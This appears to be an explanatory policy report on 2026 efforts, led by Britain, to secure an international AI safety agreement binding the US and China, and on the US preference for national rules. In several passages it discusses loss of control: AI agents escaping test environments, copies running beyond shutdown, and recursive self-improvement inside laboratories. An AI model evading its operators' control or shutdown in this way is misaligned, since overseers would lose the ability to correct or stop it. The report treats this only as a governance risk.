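# Government calls for an international AI agreement that binds the major powers

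## What governments are asking for, and what already exists

In 2026 ministers in several countries began to ask for international rules on artificial intelligence that would bind the United States and China as well as other countries. Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, did so on 6 July in *Britain's place in the new world order* (2026), an essay for the think tank Chatham House. She argued that governments should agree on shared limits and safety duties before "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima", and wanted both powers to join the negotiations, as The Next Web's *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' and calls for global rules* reported.

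The United States and China matter so much because they have most of the computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites a UN panel's finding that the United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for 15%. An agreement without those two countries would cover about a tenth of that computing power.

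### The terms of the debate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which the developer adjusts by running the program over huge quantities of text, images and code. Developers call this training, and the processing power it uses compute. Unlike a chess engine, a general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software and planning chemistry experiments, so a government cannot easily sort such models into civilian and military kinds by inspecting them.

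The frontier also keeps advancing, which makes it awkward to write into law. According to the same UN panel, the capacity of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, step by step) to do software work doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. That is roughly a threefold to eightfold increase in a year, and diplomats commonly need several years to negotiate a treaty.

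Loss of control is when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which a system does something harmful because a person wants it to. A system outside human control might pursue an aim its developers did not intend, and it might have enough access to computers, money or copies of itself that switching it off in one place achieves little. The distinction matters for diplomacy because rival governments can each hope to gain from a weapon they control, while it is harder to see how any of them would benefit from losing control of an AI system.

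Recursive self-improvement is AI building more capable AI with little or no human involvement. A model that does useful research on AI helps to produce a better model, which does the research faster, and the cycle repeats. The speed of this cycle is uncertain because each round still needs chips, electricity and time for experiments. If it did run fast, the most dangerous systems might exist inside a company for months before any customer saw them, and rules that apply only from the point of sale would take effect too late.

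The remaining terms are legal. A declaration records what governments think or intend. A compact usually goes further and lists commitments, but a government that abandons them breaks a promise but not the law. A treaty binds its parties under international law, so a state that breaches one owes the others a remedy. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a document's status depends on whether the states meant to create legal obligations, not on its title, so a text called a "compact" could be a treaty. Drafters who want no legal force tend to write that states "will" do something, instead of the "shall" used in treaties.

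Treaties also take effect in stages. A government first signs, which commits it only to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. It then ratifies, often after a vote in its legislature, and the treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified. A treaty can therefore have many signatures and still not be in force.

### What exists in December 2026

Governments have already written a fair amount about AI. The table shows the scope of the main international instruments and forums.

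| Instrument or forum | Date | United States | China | Legally binding? | Covers military use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Signed | No | No |
| Seoul summit texts | May 2024 | Signed | Attended the ministers' session, did not sign | No | No |
| Paris summit statement | February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | No | No |
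| Council of Europe convention on AI | Open for signature since September 2024; not in force | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory | Yes, for states that ratify, once in force | No: national defence is outside its scope |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Created August 2025; members appointed February 2026 | Voted against the appointments | Voted for the appointments | No: it writes reports | No: outside its mandate |
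| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Created August 2025; first session July 2026 | Took part at working level | Took part | No | No: outside its mandate |

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again. The text did not require anyone to change how they build or release models.

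Six months later, in Seoul, ministers agreed to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would count as severe. One example was a model helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. China sent a delegation to that session but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, made separate voluntary safety commitments.

At Paris in 2025, China and the United States reversed their earlier positions, with China signing the statement and the United States refusing. Britain also refused, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

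Both powers came back together at New Delhi in February 2026. By then the focus had shifted decisively from AI's hazards to spreading its benefits, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that 86 countries and two international organisations initially endorsed the declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91 endorsers.

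The two powers have signed the same text at two of the four meetings, and neither text required anything specific. The Paris statement was also vague, and they did not both sign it. Four meetings are too few to establish a firm rule, but the record is discouraging for anyone who wants both powers in a demanding agreement.

#### The Council of Europe convention

One document in the table, the Council of Europe's AI convention, is a treaty. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and it drafted the convention with help from non-members including the United States, Canada and Japan. Its website describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, give people affected by a system's decisions a way to complain,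 and tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. National authorities may also ban particular applications.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention (2024) excludes most of the activities that limits on frontier AI would need to cover. The treaty does not apply to national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided they respect international law. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

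The convention exempts defence because the Council of Europe's Statute excludes defence from the organisation's work, as the European Commission (2025) explained in its proposal on joining the convention. A later Council of Europe protocol on military AI would run into the same obstacle.

The exemption for research may matter more for loss of control, because the worry about recursive self-improvement concerns what happens inside laboratories before release, a stage the convention mostly does not cover. Problems have already occurred at that stage. One participant in a July 2026 discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed to a breach of internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's testing of prerelease models. A lawyer could argue that the convention covers such a test because the research exemption excludes harmful testing,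 but the drafters did not write that clause with runaway agents in mind.

The convention is not yet in force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026 and one ratification, by the European Union. When Canada and Japan signed, the Council of Europe explained that the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by the Council's member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. Even if four more governments had ratified the next day, the treaty could not have taken effect before February 2027.

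The one ratification, by the EU, has limited effect. In its declaration to the Council of Europe, the EU committed to applying the convention to private companies through its existing AI Act. The Act legally binds American and Chinese developers when they sell in Europe, but it does not govern what they train at home for other markets, and it exempts military and national security uses.

#### The two UN bodies

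The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025, without a vote, in its resolution on the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies. The resolution's opening paragraph limits both to the non-military domain.

The panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. It must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. When the co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the first report in July 2026, they declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

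The United States opposed even this modest arrangement. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the panel's members, with only Paraguay joining the United States against, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. China and Russia voted in favour. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, Newsday reported. The panel can only publish findings, so Washington would probably also object to a body that could inspect data centres.

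The resolution allows the Global Dialogue to meet for up to two days a year. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and Cooper's essay appeared on the opening day. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

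In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help with acquiring skills, data and computing power. Most other groups put safety first. Advocates of a safety agreement have to take this difference into account. For a state with no frontier developers and little compute, the pressing complaint about AI is often lack of access to it.

A second session follows in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs have instructions to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities for AI governance, the closest the UN process comes to negotiating a text. The General Assembly has not promised a third session. It will consider the future of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 text that led to their creation. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) says the process cannot impose binding constraints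 on the United States or China, but expects it to help other countries make their rules compatible.

### The gap

As of December 2026, no legally binding international instrument limits frontier AI in either the United States or China. The summit texts have no legal force, and the UN bodies cannot make rules. The Council of Europe convention is not in force, China has not signed it, and it would not cover defence even if both countries ratified it. Cooper likewise wrote in her essay that "there are no such agreements between global powers on AI", as quoted in Bernama's *Uk's Cooper*.

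Existing law still covers some uses of AI. Both countries are parties to the conventions that ban biological and chemical weapons, and a state that designed a nerve agent for war would breach the chemical weapons convention whether or not it used an AI model to do so. The laws of war also apply to an army whatever software it uses. But these rules govern particular acts. They do not limit how capable a model a company may train, and they do not require testing before release or a report when a system escapes its operators' control.

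International agreements cover military uses of AI even less than civilian ones. The General Assembly has adopted a separate text, the *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, which encourages dialogue but, like nearly all Assembly resolutions on the conduct of states, is only a recommendation. Negotiations on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, cover only that class of weapon, not the general-purpose models that an army might also use for planning or cyberattack.

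Washington and Beijing have begun to talk directly and have taken two political steps on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*), and in November their leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the November understanding will work.

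So governments in 2026 are asking for something new. They want the two leading powers to share commitments on the most capable models, and they want those commitments to cover the dangers the two powers' militaries care about. Not all of these governments are asking for a treaty. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reported that Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" to the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A compact in the ordinary sense would leave the legal gap open even if every member signed it.

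Governments have taken four positions on that gap. Britain wants an agreement that includes both the United States and China, and wants it before a catastrophe. The United States wants to keep its lead and opposes global governance of the technology, while China favours global rules made through the UN and a new AI organisation of its own. Other governments want binding limits on autonomous weapons, on AI in nuclear command, or on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in all areas. Much of the disagreement is over whether the danger is military in scale and whether the history of arms control supports agreeing early. The rest is over whether anyone could verify compliance and whether Washington and Beijing would sign.

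## Britain's case: agree before a catastrophe, with the US and China included

Britain mainly argues that governments should agree on AI rules before an attack or an accident forces them to. Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, made this case in a July 2026 essay, writing that AI could become the "greatest security challenge of the next decade". Keir Starmer had resigned as prime minister two weeks earlier, and Andy Burnham looked likely to replace him within weeks, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). Burnham did replace him, and Cooper is no longer foreign secretary, but Britain has kept the policy. Burnham has put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and has made Cooper's general appeal somewhat more specific.

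### Cooper's argument

Cooper told the Guardian that AI "is going to end up being the dominant foreign policy issue" of the next two years, The Next Web reported. That was a large claim in a year of wars in Ukraine and Iran.

She then wrote that countries had agreed to control nuclear weapons only once Hiroshima had shown them "the terrifying power of the new technology". Historians may dispute that account, but her argument depends only on the premise that governments tend to regulate a dangerous technology after it has killed people. She wanted them to regulate AI before it does so.

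Waiting for a catastrophe before agreeing on rules, the usual order, would be much worse this time mainly because of the risk of losing control of AI. Governments kept control of the nuclear weapons built after 1945, and diplomats could spend years negotiating while nobody used one. If an AI system escaped its operators, copies might be running on computers in many countries by the time governments agreed on rules, with no operator for the rules to bind. The argument is weaker for misuse. A large AI-assisted cyberattack would do great damage, but governments could still write rules afterwards to prevent the next one.

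Cooper also wrote that people will get the most from AI only if there is "sufficient international consensus on how to approach safety and guardrails", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK Foreign Secretary Warns World Cannot Wait for 'AI Hiroshima'*. This may be the most diplomatically useful sentence in her essay, because governments in the UN consultations ranked help with skills and computing power above safety. A proposal that offered them only restrictions on other countries' laboratories would not hold their attention for long.

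She also wanted the United States and China to take part. Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, gave a reason for this in a speech in December. "A model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere," she said, as quoted in the Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). Even a very strict agreement among Britain, the EU, Japan and Canada could leave out most of the leading models.

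The US and China each have little reason to accept a limit that does not also bind the other, because each can argue that restraint on one side alone would hand its rival the lead. Bringing both in together removes that excuse, but it also gives each a veto.

The most awkward objection to Cooper comes from Chatham House, which published her. In a March 2026 paper on the deadlock in AI governance, its researchers argued that rapid progress may become possible only once inaction harms governments and companies too much to ignore (Chatham House, 2026). They cited the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new global rules for banks. Cooper also sees a pattern of agreement following disaster, but she wants governments to avoid repeating it, while the researchers use it to forecast how AI governance will develop.

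The forecast seems more likely to prove right, but the British effort is still worthwhile. The researchers expect a crisis to create only a narrow opening for cooperation, and governments that already had a detailed draft agreement could use it far better than those without one. Smaller incidents may also create some of the pressure to cooperate that a large one would. Burnham set out his proposals days after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the ministry that pays state benefits, and he said that AI had helped the attackers.

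### Why Britain wants to be the convener

Cooper wrote that Britain had "to put our convening power to work" on AI. Convening power, the ability to bring other governments together and shape what they discuss, appeals to a country with more diplomatic reach than money. In *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy*, Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins (2026) advised the new prime minister to stop trying to do too much and to turn the limits of a mid-sized power to Britain's advantage. They thought the rivalry between the United States and China had given new value to Britain's role as a "strategic middle power".

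AI suits that role better than most subjects do. Britain hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park, and it has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, described AISI as the anchor of British influence on AI governance and compared its work to crash-testing a car. According to Carnegie, AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, and it used that access to look for vulnerabilities. Burnham has called the institute "a global asset" and credited Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister who founded it. Support from both main parties helps because the negotiation could outlast a government.

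However, Anthropic chose to give AISI access and could refuse next time. Britain's standing as a convener on AI depends partly on the goodwill of a few American companies.

Cooper's second reason for British activism was the United States. In her essay, she told readers to expect less from Washington, and The Next Web reported that she saw it stepping back from its old role as a global referee. Relations had already soured that spring, after Starmer refused permission for the first wave of military action in Iran and Donald Trump repeatedly criticised him for it. Cooper replied in March that the British government's job was not to be "outsourcing our foreign policy" (The Independent, *Yvette Cooper says UK will not 'outsource' foreign policy*, 2026).

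Britain has more reason to seek shared rules now that the United States is less dependable, but it is also less likely to get them. With Washington pulling back, someone else could organise the talks, but they could not replace the country that has most of the computing power. The Next Web similarly said of the essay that shared rules are hardest to agree on in the world Cooper described.

Cooper proposed working more closely with Europe and cooperating more outside the big trading blocs. On AI, that would give Britain partners who already regulate. It would also align Britain with different partners than in February 2025, when it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit statement, which the EU signed. The risk is that a text drafted to please Europeans could become even less acceptable to Washington.

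### Burnham's four principles

At the United Nations in September, Burnham promised to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. On 30 November, he explained what he had in mind to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair the House of Commons' select committees and question the prime minister a few times a year. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who raised the subject there, published the transcript as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

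AISI had written to Burnham the day before to warn that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read out part of the letter, then offered four principles: control, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". The Prime Minister's Office published a written version the same day, titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

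In writing, Burnham's office called for "urgent international agreement" around four "guardrails". In the committee room, he described them more modestly as "the start of a conversation about global guardrails" and said that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom. The spoken description is more accurate, because none of the four is yet a rule that a company or government could clearly break.

#### Control

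Burnham's first principle is that AI "does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and intervene. A developer would have to test its systems for unintended behaviour, monitor them in use (including inside the company) and be able to stop every copy. A state would need officials who could recognise a dangerous situation, and the legal power to order a shutdown.

Burnham did not say how much proof of control a developer must have before it builds something more capable. The British line that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" could mean that developers must show in advance that they can control what they build. That would be close to a moratorium on much more powerful systems, because AISI sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls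 for global action* (2026). The line could also mean that developers must monitor their systems and be able to switch them off. Most leading companies would say they already do this, so little would change. Governments could sign the same sentence while meaning either.

The word "we" is also vague. When criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network, the model does exactly what they want. Control in this sense protects against systems that their operators can no longer direct, but not against operators with bad intentions.

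Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the hardest case because nobody can step in once thousands of strangers run their own copies. "Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said in her December speech, as Lin (2026) reported in *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*. A strict reading of the principle would stop developers from publishing the parameters of their most capable models. This would affect China more, because its laboratories lead in open-weight development. China would therefore have a commercial reason to prefer a looser reading, whatever its views on safety.

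#### Transparency

Under the second principle, developers would tell governments and the public what they know about the risks and report incidents quickly. Such a duty needs to specify who must report, how fast, and what happens if they don't. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the British government has promised to pass, does this for cyberattacks. It will require essential services, such as health, energy and water, to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and it sets tougher fines for those that don't comply.

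Burnham's principle does not yet specify any of this. He has not said whether an incident would include an AI agent that gets out of a test environment but does no damage, or whether a company would report to its own government, to AISI or to every government that signs. He also left open how much the public would learn, and companies will want to protect trade secrets.

The choice of recipient matters most between rivals. If Washington reported that an unreleased American model had broken into outside systems, Beijing would also learn roughly how good that model is at hacking. Washington would want to withhold the report, and Beijing would want to do the same with a report about a Chinese model. Governments could share only what others need for their own defence, such as the software flaw that the system exploited. That seems workable, but someone would have to write the rule, and officials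 on both sides would have to decide during an emergency what counts as necessary.

#### Independent verification

The third principle is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham told the committee that these experts might work "embedded within the AI labs", a detail his office left out of the written version. The detail matters because experts who see only finished products would miss what a company does with a model before release.

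A partial precedent already exists. Lin reported that in October 2026 Anthropic let six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, see roughly as much as the company's internal risk assessors do. METR does not need Anthropic's permission to publish what it finds, but the company can still keep some material from being published, such as customer data or details of how a model is built.

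Byrne pressed Burnham on this weakness. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe, and he asked whether the laboratories would go along with the four principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him governments needed to intervene. Such willingness is useful, but as long as access depends on it, the company decides who gets in and has a say in what they publish. For the checks to be independent, someone else has to decide both, as well as what happens to a developer that fails.

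The duties of states are even less clear. In arms control, verification means that governments check on one another, whereas Burnham's experts would check companies. China could not rely on American or British experts to inspect American laboratories, and the United States would not rely on Chinese experts to inspect Chinese ones. The principle could therefore work well within one country without giving two rivals any new reason to trust each other. Burnham would need to add some way for Beijing and Washington to see evidence about each other's laboratories.

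#### AI for good

Burnham's last principle is that the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, with developers building it for science and medicine and keeping it away from bad actors. Much of this is an aim rather than a duty, but the part about access calls for specific action. Burnham told the committee that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". In practice, developers would vet their customers and withhold the most dangerous capabilities from most of them, and states would police exports and the theft of models.

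The United States and China will not agree on who the bad actors are. In January 2025, the US put Zhipu, the Chinese developer that made voluntary safety commitments at Seoul, on a trade blacklist. China would presumably resist any wording that seemed to justify such measures. Drafters could avoid this dispute by naming only terrorists and criminals, but then the text would not cover armies. None of the four principles mentions military use, even though the policy began with a comparison to Hiroshima.

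Metreweli made the more specific proposal that when a model has serious offensive capabilities, its developer should give priority to defenders. A company could do this by letting banks, hospitals and software firms use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before giving anyone else access. AISI's early access to Mythos served much the same purpose.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The G20's members are the European Union, the African Union and 19 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and India, so Britain does not have to create a new forum or negotiate whom to invite. The country that holds the presidency sets the agenda and hosts the meetings for a year, but it cannot impose a declaration, because leaders normally adopt them by consensus.

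Before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion. The United States will hand over the G20 presidency to Britain at the summit. Britain can then convene officials and ministers throughout 2027, and the leaders meet that November.

That is a long wait because, at the rate the UN panel estimated, the capacity of AI agents to do software work would grow roughly three- to sevenfold between the two summits. Burnham said that, on all the advice he had received, governments will need to make the decisive choices in this period. Metreweli went further and called recursive self-improvement "imminent". If she is right, it could happen before leaders sign the compact that was supposed to prepare them for it.

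Companies could start using AISI's standards as soon as the institute finishes them, without waiting for an international agreement, and Burnham has already offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to developers. He has also begun to lobby the companies himself. He spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind the weekend before his statement, and he planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI. But these steps depend on companies being willing to cooperate, and they do not secure the commitment from the American and Chinese governments that Cooper thought essential.

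#### Would it matter that the compact is not binding?

Burnham has not proposed a treaty, so a sceptic could fairly object that a government might endorse the compact in November and ignore it weeks later without legal consequences.

Britain can reasonably reply that an American president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty but can endorse a political text alone, and that such texts can change behaviour when regulators act on them. The best precedent comes from the G20, whose leaders set up the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, at a London summit that Britain chaired, to watch over the world's banking system. Neither the board's recommendations nor Basel III, the set of bank standards that followed, is legally binding between states, but national regulators wrote much of Basel III into rules that their banks must obey. If other countries treated AISI's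 standards in the same way, a compact could have a substantial practical effect without being legally binding.

The comparison also exposes two weaknesses in Britain's case. The leaders of 2009 met about seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, so the banking rules are another agreement reached after a disaster. Those leaders also had domestic regulators with legal power over banks, while most G20 countries, Britain included, have no equivalent for frontier AI developers.

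Vague wording may be a bigger problem than legal status. The four principles, as Burnham has stated them, would fail the test of practical clarity that Britain applied to the Paris statement. A non-binding promise to report a defined class of incident within 24 hours would achieve more than a binding promise to keep AI under human control, because other governments could see whether a signatory had kept the reporting promise. AISI's standards are the obvious place to define those incidents.

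Britain also faces a G20 whose ministers in September backed an American push to avoid new AI regulators, as TechRepublic reported in *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. Britain could in theory go ahead without the United States, as the other members did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration at a summit that the United States boycotted. But that would abandon the requirement that both the United States and China take part, which distinguishes the British proposal from the many existing AI texts. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the presidency to seek guardrails against loss of control, and sets the same requirement.

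### International agreement first, domestic law later

Britain is asking other countries to accept duties that it has not yet imposed at home. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy, the government settled by 2022 on a "pro-innovation" strategy under which existing regulators would supervise uses of AI with a light touch. After ChatGPT appeared, ministers set up the institute that became AISI and hosted the Bletchley summit, but they did not regulate the development of frontier models. Labour promised such regulation when it won the 2024 election but had not introduced it a year later.

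Pressure for a law has continued. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, one speaker called for legislation based on principles such as trust, transparency and accountability, and complained that businesses and citizens lacked "clarity, consistency and coherence" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go, and even on which risks they should address. The government will find it hard to get twenty delegations to agree on those points while its own ministers have not settled them.

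Burnham's statement of 30 November did include domestic measures, but they mostly concern the victims of AI rather than its makers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It does not yet cover government services such as the Department for Work and Pensions, and the government has promised only to review whether it should. Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and pointed to another £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. He asked developers to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation.

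Britain has respectable reasons to put the international agreement first. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American company that could move sensitive work elsewhere. A strict British law might therefore drive some research abroad without making it any safer. Metreweli also argued that regulation "will lag the exponential development of this technology", so developers should not "wait to be compelled" but should adopt "an adaptive moral framework". King Charles had gathered industry executives that same week to present a set of principles for responsible development.

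The argument that laws are too slow is only half convincing. Laws do lag, but Parliament could pass a short statute giving AISI the right to test models and receive incident reports, and leave the technical details to standards that AISI updates. A moral framework is quicker because nobody has to accept it. The companies most likely to adopt one already let evaluators in, and the danger may come from a company that doesn't.

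The argument about Britain's small share of the industry is stronger, but it only partly supports the ministers' position. The EU has shown that a large market can impose duties on foreign developers who want to sell there. Britain's market is smaller, but a British statute would also be useful in diplomacy. It would give negotiators a working text to show other governments, with definitions that lawyers had already tested. It would also answer the obvious objection from the US or China that Britain wants other countries to open their laboratories to inspectors while AISI still needs permission to enter those in London.

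### Hotlines with China

Britain wants to negotiate with China over AI while treating it as a security threat. Cooper defended this approach on a visit to Beijing in June 2026. She acknowledged "areas of disagreement" but told the vice-president, Han Zheng, that both countries had an interest in protecting the international order, according to The Independent's *Cooper says UK and China have 'shared interest'* (2026). Critics at home wanted a harder line because of China's treatment of the Uighurs and the imprisonment of the democracy campaigner Jimmy Lai. Cooper accused them of wanting a "cancel culture" foreign policy, as Alliance News reported in *UK's Cooper in Beijing defends warming relations towards China* (2026).

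Metreweli applied the same argument to AI in a speech at the Doha Forum, a policy conference in Qatar. The government published the text as *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (SIS is MI6's official name). The argument is striking from the head of an intelligence service that spends much of its time on hostile states. She described a world of "unpeace", in which states harm one another through sabotage and cyberattacks that fall short of war. Unlike wars, which have rules and a recognised beginning and end, these attacks have no established norms, she said, so it can be hard to know when to act and how to respond, and the risk of miscalculation grows. She warned that increasingly autonomous tools, which developers are training "in this time of tension", could add "unprecedented danger".

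AI adds to the uncertainty because a government whose power grid fails may not know whether a foreign state attacked it, criminals attacked it with a downloaded model, or an AI agent escaped from a test. Each case calls for a different response, and officials may have only hours to choose. Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026) reported that MI6 is also tracking the possibility that AI could speed up the development of chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, where a wrong guess about who is responsible would do even more harm.

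Metreweli's proposals to China follow from this. "We need not agree on everything," she said, but the two countries could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing and evaluation, and keeping humans in control. Apart from the last, these are narrower than Burnham's principles and easier to carry out. States set up hotlines even with adversaries, and a hotline can be useful without friendship or a shared view of what AI is for. Metreweli also spoke of the value of "quiet channels" to adversaries, who she said are often just as concerned by the changes under way.

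A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary. Britain would also have to explain how its line would relate to the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. A separate British line to Beijing would help with an attack on Britain, but an incident involving an American company's model would probably need all three governments on the call.

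Metreweli wanted developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to have their most advanced models independently tested before release. This request suits open-weight models best, because a later fix does nothing for someone who keeps the old version. Alibaba said in August that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times in six months. Metreweli called release "a one-way door", but she did not ask China to stop publishing models. She said that Chinese laboratories were "at the cutting edge of open-weight development" and that the Chinese government had "a valuable voice" in managing the risks. Beijing could accept testing before release without giving up its laboratories' way of doing business, so testing is a more promising opening offer than a strict principle of control.

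Testing before release, however, would come too late to catch recursive self-improvement, which Metreweli sees as the most urgent danger, because it would happen earlier, inside the company. Burnham's idea of experts who work inside the laboratories would cover that stage. It is also the request that the United States and China have the most reason to refuse, because those experts would see the systems that each country most wants to hide from the other.

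## The American position: keep the lead and reject global regulation

The US government agrees with Britain that AI matters greatly for national security, but it draws a different conclusion. Officials in Donald Trump's administration argue that whoever leads in AI will set the terms of security, so the United States must stay ahead. They think international regulators would slow the country down and give its rivals a say in American policy, and they want each country to make its own rules. A series of incidents involving American models pushed the administration towards some safety measures in 2026, but these are mostly voluntary and apply only within the United States.

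### Why Washington wants to lead

In July 2025 the White House set out its strategy in *America's AI Action Plan*. One of the plan's three parts covers diplomacy and security. It notes that the United States leads in data centres, computing hardware and models, and aims to use that lead to build a lasting alliance while stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". It calls for selling American chips, models and software to allies, enforcing export controls on chips more strictly, and countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

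Trump wrote in the plan that technologies such as AI could "reshape the global balance of power", as quoted in GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. If he is right, the leading country will be the first to find new means of attack and defence, and other countries' banks, ministries and armies will depend on its products. An international limit on AI capability would bind the leader first, because the countries behind could keep working until they reached the limit. If an international body set the limit, China would have a say in it.

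In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. He said "bureaucratic management" would not lead to a flourishing future. In a written statement at the UN's 2025 session, the United States called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive" and said AI governance "must respect national sovereignty".

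Kratsios also dismissed existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, as an "ideological fixation", according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The American case depends heavily on this judgement. Staying ahead is a reasonable defence if the main danger is a hostile state with better AI, but a bigger lead would not help if the main danger is losing control of the most advanced systems, and the leading country will probably face that danger first.

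The objection to centralised control is stronger against a UN agency that licenses models, which Washington could not veto in the General Assembly, than against Andy Burnham's proposed compact. Under the compact, governments would agree on common duties and enforce them at home. The United States already belongs to many agreements of that kind. It would still have to accept some limits on its own policy, but no international official would control its laboratories.

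The administration opposes central rules at the UN, but it does not always favour local control. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists a December 2025 order against the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that varying state laws would create. The administration's more consistent aim is to keep rules from slowing American developers.

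### The sovereignty sentence at Chapel Hill

In 2026 the United States held the presidency of the G20, the forum where Britain hopes to reach its agreement. On 2 September innovation ministers from the G20 countries met at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and urged governments to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" and make their own policies, which they said still allowed for "engagement in international discussions". The same sentence appears in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which the ministers adopted at the meeting.

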